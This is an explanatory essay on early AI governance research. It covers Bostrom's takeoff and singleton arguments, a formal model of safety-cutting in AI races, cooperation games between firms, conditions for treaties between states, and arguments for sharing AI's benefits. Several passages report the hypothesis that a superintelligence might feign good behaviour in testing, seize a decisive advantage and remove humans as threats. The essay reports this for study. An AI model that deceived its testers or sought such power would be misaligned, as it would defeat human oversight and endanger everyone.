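# Early AI Governance Research, 2017–2020: Superintelligence as a Problem of Many States, Firms and Publics

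## The problem as it stood before 2017: one project and one superintelligence

AI governance is the set of norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the field that studies them. One branch of the field grew out of worries about superintelligence, a general machine intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability in almost every domain. This branch took shape between roughly 2016 and 2020, mostly at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its researchers asked how governments, companies and populations could get through the arrival of very powerful AI together, and who would share in the resulting wealth.

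Earlier writers had mostly worked on the narrower problem of how whoever builds the first superintelligence could keep it under control. In the best-known treatment, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) reasoned step by step from a sudden rise in machine intelligence to a single project controlling the future. The book sold more than 250,000 copies and appeared in 31 languages, according to the University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a case study of the institute's influence.

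### From a fast takeoff to a single winner

The argument starts with speed. Suppose someone builds a machine about as capable as a human being across the board. How long until it is superintelligent? Bostrom calls this passage the takeoff and writes its pace as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from the project's engineers and from useful work elsewhere in the world. As the system improves, it can do more of this work itself, until it contributes more than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. After that, every gain in capability adds to the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k and the system does all the work, its intelligence I grows exponentially,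 because dI/dt = I/k has the solution I = Ae^(t/k).

In his second, more dramatic illustration, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's power. After the crossover, a system that used to double in capability every 18 months takes only 7.5 months to double for the first time, and grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Bostrom presents both illustrations as toy models, since nobody knows the real shape of the recalcitrance curve. But he gives reasons to think improvement could come easily around the human level. There may be plenty of spare hardware on which to run more and faster copies, and a machine that reads with real understanding could get through a great library in weeks. He concludes that a fast or medium takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but doesn't rule out a slow one.

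A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to let it determine the future against all opposition. Whether the first project gets such a lead depends partly on how long the takeoff lasts. The first project will probably finish before the second begins if the takeoff takes hours, days or weeks, but several projects will probably go through it at the same time if it takes years or decades. To gauge typical leads, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile. The leader was between one and 60 months ahead of its nearest follower.

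In a medium takeoff, a modest early lead can become enormous. Suppose a project needs a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence and reaches the crossover after nine months, while a rival follows six months behind. Both are in takeoff at the same time, so they appear to be in a contest, but the leader becomes strongly superintelligent three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

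The first project to build superintelligence might use it to form what Bostrom called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A tyranny would count, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that stayed in the background and enforced a few rules, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. Any singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but a bad one has no neighbours to overtake it, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live. Bostrom thought life originating on Earth would more likely than not end up in a singleton eventually.

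The United States' nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a rough parallel. Some people urged the country to use it, either by threatening a first strike on any rival programme or by bargaining for a strong world government. Neither happened. Bostrom thought a superintelligence in the same position would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage.

The outcome then depends on the system's goals, about which Bostrom presents two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and removing threats. Humans are made of usable matter and could pose a threat, so if a superintelligence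 has such goals and a decisive strategic advantage, human extinction is a plausible default outcome. Testing the system first does not help much, because a sufficiently intelligent system with bad goals has good reason to behave well until its makers can no longer stop it.

Bostrom states the control problem from the point of view of the project's sponsor, who needs to make sure that the superintelligence carries out the sponsor's goals. The scientists the sponsor hires may have their own agenda, but this is a familiar problem that background checks and audits can deal with. Controlling the superintelligence itself requires new techniques. They have to work in the first superintelligent system, before it gains a decisive advantage, because nobody can correct them afterwards.

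### Doubts about the single winner

Many early critics disputed the middle step in this chain, from a fast takeoff to one project ahead of the whole world. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), an admiring review by a researcher who later worked at FHI, collected several of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks through many good modules. He saw no single place to improve it, so one project could hardly improve much faster than everyone else. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that growing complexity might become an obstacle that more computing power would not overcome.

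The computer scientist Paul Christiano made the economic case as a guest contributor to *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book. New technologies usually spread. A small group with an invention earns most by selling or leasing it widely, and even in wartime allies have reasons to share. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely.

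AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a later defence of Bostrom's conclusion, contains the usual next moves in the debate. The defender argues that a superintelligence dropped into a world of unaided humans could surely out-innovate all of them. The usual reply is that the rest of the world would be going through an intelligence explosion of its own. That seems to be the crux. Christiano himself granted that a very fast change would produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most people by surprise. The two sides disagree about how abrupt the change will be and how many people will see it coming, and a handful of Cold War lead times can't settle that.

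The disagreement matters for governance. If Christiano is right, several owners will hold extremely powerful systems at once, and one careful project that solves its own control problem will not make the world safe. Even if Bostrom is right, many actors are involved until one wins, and how they treat one another before then affects how careful the winner is.

### What Bostrom said about many actors, and what he left open

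Bostrom also devoted a chapter to multipolar outcomes, in which several powers of comparable strength emerge from the transition. He discussed wages, capital, population growth and the chance that a singleton would still form later, perhaps by treaty. He was wary of a multipolar world because competition could drive living standards down to subsistence, erode human values or lead to war.

He also proposed the common good principle, a norm under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A firm might honour it by adopting a "windfall clause", under which shareholders keep profits up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and everything above that goes to all of humanity. Making the promise costs a firm almost nothing at the time, because hardly any firm expects to reach the ceiling.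 In 2020 an Oxford team developed the idea into a detailed legal proposal.

These passages are short, though, and come near the end of a long book. Brundage found the closing chapters lucid but rather abstract. For example, Bostrom recommends that competing teams hold stakes in one another so that losing the race hurts less, but Brundage saw no way to get rival companies to do this in a market economy. He also questioned how much progress the common good principle represented, since people have long called for socially responsible technology.

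A deeper gap in the framing is that it doesn't specify whose wishes the superintelligence should carry out. Bostrom writes that the sponsor in the control problem could be anyone from a single individual to humanity as a whole. A perfect solution would therefore serve a dictator as well as a parliament and, judged purely as control, would be a success in either case.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale and an associate of FHI, approached the problem through international politics. In a 2017 talk in Boston to a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, Dafoe described a conjecture then in circulation. It held that giving an AI the right values might not be so hard if its developers have time to test the finished system, much as drug companies run trials, but almost impossible if they don't. In that case, researchers should study whether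 conditions outside the laboratory give developers the time and incentive to test. The conjecture is in tension with Bostrom's warning that a clever system can fake its way through tests. The conclusion still holds, though, because anyone who distrusts testing needs even more time to find something better.

How much time a project has depends heavily on its rivals. Bostrom described a race dynamic, in which the value of being ahead pushes actors to give up safety for speed, and he and two colleagues had already built a formal model of it. He expected governments to nationalise promising projects at home and perhaps to steal or sabotage those abroad. He also saw that rivals would find it hard to reach an agreement. At the Reykjavík summit of 1986, for example, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, and Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him.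 But Bostrom only sketched which agreements states might keep and how one government could check on another's AI programme.

Firms raise a separate problem that has little to do with who reaches superintelligence first. Dafoe described it in a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). An AI company with many customers collects more data, which improves its product and attracts more customers. A few incumbents may end up with a global oligopoly, and countries without such a company may turn to protectionism to build a national champion. Dafoe thought that even without further scientific advances, the AI of 2018 could cause these problems, as well as mass unemployment, pervasive surveillance and weaker nuclear deterrence as sensors got better at finding submarines.

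Whoever builds a superintelligence puts everyone on the planet at risk, including people who never agreed to it. Bostrom acknowledges this and concludes that fairness requires at least that everyone get a share of the gains. He says much less about giving everyone a say in the decision. Dafoe reported that two heads of leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, were asking what voting rule should govern a superintelligence once they had built one. A one-paragraph windfall clause for sharing the gains leaves open who would collect the money and what would happen if a firm refused to pay.

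### A field of about a dozen people

The first sustained attempt to address these questions was *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, a working paper that Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn circulated at Oxford in 2016. It listed properties that good policy should have, including that benefits be widely shared.

In a talk the following year, Dafoe tried to recruit people to the subject, which he called AI grand strategy. He opened with a lesson from his career studying the causes of war. Most wars are small, but the two world wars account for most of the battle deaths, so a researcher who wants to reduce the harm of war should study the rare, enormous ones. He thought AI deserved attention for the same reason. In a survey of AI researchers that he had helped to run, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human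 extinction. He was then helping to build an "AI Politics and Policy Group" at FHI, and he told the audience that the field needed virtually every skill set.

AI governance research started from very little. People at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI remarked that AI strategy was where technical AI safety had been two years before. To show how marginal safety had been then, Dafoe repeated a story about a doctoral student and their supervisor who ran into each other at a safety conference in Puerto Rico, neither having known that the other was interested. In May 2018 he told Wiblin and Harris that "almost a dozen of us" were working on governance at Oxford. His *GovAI Annual Report 2018* lists five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, so the dozen presumably included many people with jobs elsewhere.

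In 2018 the Governance of AI Program became the Center for the Governance of AI, still inside FHI and with Dafoe as director, and published his research agenda for the field. Funding came mainly from philanthropy. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker co-founded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, awarded £13.3 million to FHI as a whole. Dafoe also reported $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, and $250,000 from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund for joint work with the political scientist Baobao Zhang. The Leverhulme Trust also gave support.

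The Center later left the university and continued as an independent organisation under the name GovAI. On 16 April 2024, a four-paragraph statement replaced the website of its former host, the Future of Humanity Institute, and announced that the institute had closed (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*).

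## A model of the AI race and the case for cooperation

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how far teams of AI developers would cut their precautions if each wanted to finish first. FHI issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Bostrom, Dafoe and a group at OpenAI drew on it in their later work on competition between developers.

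### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome.

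A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a reckless team can beat a much more capable one when μ is small.

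In the model's Nash equilibrium, each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose. This choice depends on what the team knows, and Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases.

In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. "Racing to the Precipice" treats this as close to the real situation in AI research, where groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety (s = 1) if that exceeds 1.

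In another case, each team knows its own capability x but not anyone else's. Weak teams then compensate by taking risks, and the formula becomes s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

The remaining case, in which everyone knows every team's capability, is the most useful for thinking about policy. The most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead determines how careful it can be without losing.

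### How much safety a lead can buy

Call the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up D, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so that is what it can expect from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s and the runner-up can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

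s − D ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the intermediate algebra.

If the lead is D = 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum, e = 1, the leader can keep its precautions no higher than s = 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. The runner-up would accept any chance of disaster rather than lose, so the leader has to cut its precautions far enough that the runner-up couldn't overtake it even with none.

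If e falls to 0.5, the leader can hold s = 0.6 and the risk drops to 40%. The runner-up expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from letting the leader win and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 from overtaking, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. If the leader held s = 0.8 instead, the runner-up would expect 0.4 from letting the leader win and 0.5 from overtaking, so it would try to overtake. At e = 0.3, the leader can be completely safe.

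Sharing the gains therefore improves safety, because it reduces enmity (e), the gap between the value to a team of winning and the value of a rival winning safely. If the runner-up could count on half the value of a rival's success, e would be 0.5 in the example. The leader would then take more precautions because the runner-up would have less reason to overtake it. Later researchers extended the model to include binding promises to share windfall profits.

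Sharing profits addresses only part of the enmity, though. A government that expects its rival to use AI to dominate it won't be much reassured by a share of the profits. The runner-up also has to believe the promise of a share while the race is still on, because that is when it decides whether to cut corners on safety.

The size of the lead is itself a matter of luck in the model. Averaging over the possible capabilities, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for a few sample values:

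| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

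Surprisingly, the world is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If teams know every team's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. If they know only their own, a strong team expects to win anyway and stays careful, so the danger comes mainly from races in which every team is weak. As μ grows, such races become rare faster than close races do. When both μ and e are low, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, as in the last row of the table, but complete ignorance is still safest.

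Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research towards approaches in which a team gains little by skimping on safety. They also wanted rivals to build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims and merge into joint projects. They thought teams might sometimes do better to keep their capabilities secret, but noted that secrecy makes trust harder to build. I think this difficulty is more serious than they suggest, because an agreement on safety needs some way to check what the other side is doing, and an inspector who can see a rival's precautions will probably also learn how capable it is.

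### Openness and the size of the lead

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines openness, one factor that changes the leader's margin over its rivals. Most leading AI laboratories published their research at the time, and OpenAI had named itself for openness. Bostrom saw little wrong with this in the short run, since shared code costs almost nothing to copy and spreads useful technology faster.

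He was more worried about the final stretch before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, they will differ only in computing power and data. More groups will then be close to the front, and the leader's margin will shrink.

A leading team with a thin margin risks losing its lead if it pauses. Suppose making a system controllable takes six months and can only start once the rest of the system is finished. A team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one, and a larger field is more likely to include a team willing to go ahead without safeguards. The leading team also risks being overtaken if its safe system runs, for example, a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With a comfortable lead, it could accept the slower system for a while and use the time to find better methods or organise global coordination.

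Supporters of openness argued that it would stop a small group from monopolising AI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agreed that openness made a monopoly less likely, but doubted that many AI systems would protect humanity by keeping one another in check, noting that competition among modern humans had done little to help other hominid species. Systems built from the same public code might also all have the same flaw.

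In the race model, openness reduces D, but it may also reduce e, because a team that expects access to the winner's technology has less to fear from losing. Safety depends on the ratio of the two, so openness could raise or lower it. Bostrom was more confident about openness on safety techniques and goals, which lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans without necessarily giving them the means to catch up.

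All of this assumes that a small lead is more dangerous than a large one. In his research agenda, *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) called the idea plausible and important but asked whether it was robust. He cited a 2004 model by Johannes Hörner in which a technology race is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

### Companies that would rather be careful

The race model has no customers, courts or regulators. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, added them in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper asks why AI companies might underinvest in safety even if most of them would prefer not to.

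In most industries an unsafe product costs its maker money through lost sales, lawsuits and fines. "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) gives this as the most plausible reason why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also benefit from getting to market early. The same pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and many of the possible harms fall on people who never bought it. Regulators struggle to understand the technology, and companies can move to another country. If progress came in a sudden leap, a company might gain such a large advantage that customers and courts would have little influence over it.

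This creates a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to gain by cutting corners. Companies "cooperate" here by continuing to invest an acceptable amount in safety. They can still compete on everything else.

Askell and colleagues write the choice as a game between two companies. A company gets a if both cooperate, b if it alone cooperates, c if it alone cuts corners and d if both do. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

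pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Five factors make this more likely, one for each quantity. High trust means that p is high. Shared upside means that a is high, so both companies gain a lot from mutual care. Low exposure means that b isn't too bad, so a careful company can survive a careless rival. Low advantage means that c is low, so a company gains little by being careless when its rival is careful. Shared downside means that d is low, so both suffer if both are careless.

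In an invented example with a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, cutting corners has an expected payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the company believes about its rival, so trust alone can't help. If a fine reduces c to 2, cooperating becomes the better choice when p is above one half. If a compensation scheme also raises b to 0.5, p only has to exceed one third, so even companies that don't trust each other very much can cooperate.

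An industry can regulate itself, though the record is mixed. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. For AI, they recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of development to oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

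They thought a one-off game probably made the outlook seem too bleak, because companies that meet repeatedly can reward good behaviour and retaliate against bad. This would be less reassuring if progress were very rapid, since only one round might count. Real companies can also neglect safety without meaning to, and their rivals may be unable to tell whether they are keeping an agreement.

### Six conditions for agreement between states

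States have no regulator above them that can fine those that cheat. Dafoe described the tools they do have as ranging from informal norms, through non-binding agreements and treaties, to permanent institutions, including international agencies. Norms can develop without formal consent but tend to be crude, while treaties can specify each side's obligations but are harder to reach.

He conjectured that agreement on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would be more likely under six conditions. He thought AI compared badly with other fields on four of them:

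| Condition | Dafoe's judgement in 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1. Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement | Could be favourable, if they come to see racing as an existential risk and cooperation as hugely valuable |
| 2. They otherwise trust each other | Favourable by the standards of past arms races, because China and the West got on relatively well |
| 3. They agree on what compliance consists of | Unfavourable |
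| 4. Anyone can verify compliance easily and quickly | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
| 5. A side that keeps its word loses little if the other cheats | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
| 6. The incentives to cheat are otherwise low | Unfavourable |

The fifth condition depends partly on "breakout time", the time a cheating party needs to turn a violation into an advantage. If breakout time is long, the other side can notice the violation and respond.

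Trust between the United States and China has weakened since 2018. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) recounts. In 2025 the Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI.

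Relations then improved somewhat. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

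The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as ChinaTechNews.com explained in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese version of the agreement uses "AI". On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue.

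The agreement advances the first condition, since both governments now officially treat the risks as a subject for discussion between them. It does much less for the third and fourth. An incident channel could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but each side still has to take the other's word for what happened. There is nothing to verify yet because the announced terms contain no limits on AI development.

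*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence. One alternative it proposed was an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

The last two conditions look worse than they did in 2018. AI companies now forecast rapid and possibly transformative advances, so a country or firm that holds back could lose a great deal if its rival doesn't. Anthropic, a developer known for its emphasis on safety, removed a commitment from its safety policy for roughly this reason. *The AI Race*, an essay critical of the race metaphor, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In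 Askell and colleagues' terms, the company had low trust and high exposure.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Kaplan's explanation also illustrates an objection to thinking of AI development as a race. People who keep hearing that they are in a race may start to behave as though they were. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argued that describing AI development as an "arms race" misrepresented the risks and added new ones.

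The race model shows how this could happen, because teams act on what they believe. Suppose a leader has a real advantage of 0.6 and faces maximum enmity, so it can keep its safety level, s, at 0.6. If alarming talk convinces it that its advantage is only 0.3, it will cut s to 0.3, and the risk of disaster will rise from 40% to 70% although its rival has done nothing. Talk that makes a rival seem more hostile has the same effect, because it raises a team's estimate of enmity, e.

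Some evidence suggests that talk of an AI race with China is exaggerated. Transformer found no mention of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence in China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, which concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese government also had not tried to centralise computing power, as a serious state-led project would probably require. Meanwhile, the idea of a race was useful to American companies. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead.

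The story may also have weakened the people in China who wanted more caution. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American plan made it very hard for them to argue for safety guardrails.

The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it develops the 2018 objection more than it independently confirms it. Its argument is strongest on relations between governments. Some Chinese companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence, and American laboratories are competing with one another. Better rhetoric might make an agreement easier to reach, but it would not remove the commercial rewards for getting ahead.

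Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether those rewards justify rushing. She argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor, so people can race when their situation doesn't call for it. This is compatible with the model, in which a team that wins with no precautions gets nothing. A competitor that understood the danger and didn't much mind losing would slow down voluntarily.

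The model's most basic assumption, that every increase in safety slows development, is doubtful too. An AI that doesn't do what its users want is a poor product, so some safety work makes a system more useful. Askell and colleagues assume only that safety work contributes less to speed than other investments would, so it may still contribute something. They also acknowledge that being first may not be worth much. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and companies may have to keep competing for the lead indefinitely.

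If some precautions leave a team better off, even a ruthless team will take them, and competition will threaten only the rest. But the rest could include the most important precautions. A company has a commercial reason to make its system reliable in everyday use, but much less reason to spend six months checking a finished system for a rare and catastrophic failure while a competitor is about to release its own.

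## The policy desiderata paper and its argument for sharing the benefits

In the race model, a team has less reason to neglect safety if it expects to share in a rival's success. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argued for sharing the benefits for reasons that would apply even without a race. The paper, a chapter in a collection on the ethics of AI, is the final version of their 2016 working paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, which they revised substantially in 2018.

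The chapter lists twelve desiderata, or properties a good policy should have, without prescribing specific policies. Bostrom and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence will arrive this century. They also assume that cheap machines will then do almost all human work, including scientific research, and that the economy will grow far faster than it does now. Given these assumptions, they ask what governments, companies and others should want.

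### Advice for people who disagree about values

People disagree about how much economic equality matters, so advice on sharing an enormous gain in wealth would normally have to start by arguing for one moral theory, or by assuming one and working out what follows. Bostrom and colleagues instead look for changes in circumstances that should shift people's views in the same direction, whatever they believed before.

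They call this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are moral and political positions, and each arrow shows how someone who holds that position should adjust it. A person who now gives a goal a weight of X should give it a weight of f(X) under a set of special circumstances.

In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount. Suppose a libertarian gives economic equality a weight of 1 out of 10 and a socialist gives it 7. If superintelligence is a reason for anyone to add 2, they end up at 3 and 9. They disagree as much as before, but both should want more equality than they do today, and an adviser can tell them so without deciding which of them is right. The function could also be more complicated. Some kinds of inequality might stop mattering while others became more important, so people would need to think about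 equality differently.

The method fails if superintelligence has unrelated implications for every ideology, because the analyst then has to work through the views one at a time. Bostrom and colleagues also rule out advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, they would not list "attack each other more" as a desideratum, even if superintelligence gave every country a stronger reason to attack the others.

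*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of the 2018 version, interpreted the approach as saying little more than that facts matter separately from values. A commenter replied that it requires facts to matter in a *shared* way. Someone who cares mainly about material consumption may draw quite different conclusions from an economic boom than someone who cares mainly about dignity and relationships.

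The commenter has a point, because the chapter's main arguments for sharing appeal to different people: one to those who accept norms of fairness, another to those who dislike risk, and another to those who are at least slightly generous. Someone with none of these traits has no reason to be persuaded. But most people have at least one, which may be enough to make the method useful.

### The list

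| Heading | Desideratum | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence eventually arrives and creates new wealth, and useful AI products reach people soon |
| | AI safety | Developers have affordable ways to make AI behave as intended, and good reasons to use them |
| | Conditional stabilization | Drastic stabilising measures are available and used if, and only if, catastrophe would follow without them |
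| | Non-turbulence | Political systems adapt without too much chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone exposed to the risk gets some share of the gains |
| | Epsilon-magnanimity | Values that cost only a minute share of a very rich world's resources are in fact satisfied |
| | Continuity | Order holds, and wealth and power don't become more concentrated or reshuffled than necessary |
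| Population | Mind crime prevention | People avoid mistreating sentient digital minds |
| | Population policy | Societies coordinate the creation of new beings, so that numbers don't outrun resources or swamp elections |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom, technical understanding | Whoever governs the transition can question old assumptions and understands the technology |
| | Speed and decisiveness | Institutions can act quickly and globally, or slow the technology down |
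| | Adaptability | Laws and norms can change to fit new circumstances |

According to the reader's notes, the 2016 version had only one desideratum under the last heading, "responsibility and wisdom". The reader found the recommendations reasonable but wasn't sure how many of the important issues the list covered, or why it was worth making so early. The notes suggest that Bostrom was setting up a policy group with Dafoe and simply wrote down the obvious policy implications of *Superintelligence* as a starting point.

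Bostrom and colleagues say the list is incomplete, and they don't rank its items, although some conflict. For example, an elderly person who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing has a reason to want it quickly, while someone more worried about extinction has a reason to wait for better safety techniques.

### A share for everyone exposed to the risk

Bostrom and colleagues argue for universal benefit on the grounds that everyone shares the risk of developing superintelligence. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence has no part in the project, but she will die with everyone else if a superintelligence destroys humanity. They conclude that fairness entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits if the project goes well. The argument covers at least every human alive at the time of the transition.

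The paper generalises the idea into a Risk Compensation Principle. Courts usually make the person responsible for a harm pay for it afterwards. This can't work if the victim is dead or the damage is greater than the responsible party could ever pay. Under the principle, policymakers should consider arranging compensation for the risk itself in such cases. Bostrom and colleagues warn against applying the principle too strictly, because innovators also create benefits for strangers who never pay for them, and charging innovators for the risks while ignoring those benefits could discourage useful experiments.

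Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes a similar argument about legal liability. Nobody can sue an AI company after a catastrophe too large to insure, so courts should hold the company liable for creating the risk. They could do this when a smaller accident revealed that a system was dangerous. The proposal is mainly meant to make developers more careful, while the Risk Compensation Principle is about what the people at risk receive.

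How large would the girl's share have to be? The argument calls for a "commensurate" portion, but the desideratum itself asks only for "some share", which is much weaker. One way to set a minimum is to require that the project improve her prospects overall. If the chance of disaster is p, a disaster would cost her L, and her share is worth B, this means

(1 − p)B > pL

Suppose she could otherwise expect to live another 60 years. In the survey that Dafoe helped to run, the median estimate of the risk of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. At that risk, her share has to be worth at least a little over three extra years of life to her. If the risk is 20%, it has to be worth at least 15. A token payment wouldn't be enough, but access to greatly improved medicine might be.

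She may also face the risk more than once. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström makes this point about the release of new AI models. If a company considers a 2% chance of extinction acceptable for one model, it would presumably accept the same chance for the next, and so would its competitors. After a few dozen releases, he observes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. At exactly 2% each, it would take 35 releases.

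### Compensation without consent

Even a generous share might not make it acceptable to impose the risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) examines this problem without discussing AI, using the example of ten million people who live under flight paths and get nothing from air travel. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling debris, so about ten will be injured. One compensation scheme would pay each injured person $500,000, while another would pay everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards.

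Both schemes cost about $5 million, and before anything falls, they are worth the same to a risk-neutral person. But Endörfer thinks that people who suffer serious harm should be compensated for the harm itself, and that it would be callous to tell Jeb, an Amish farmer who has lost an arm, that his 50 cents was enough.

If the harm is human extinction, nobody will be left to pay or receive compensation. Universal benefit therefore compensates people for having been put at risk. It resembles the 50 cents, except that people get it later and only if the disaster doesn't happen.

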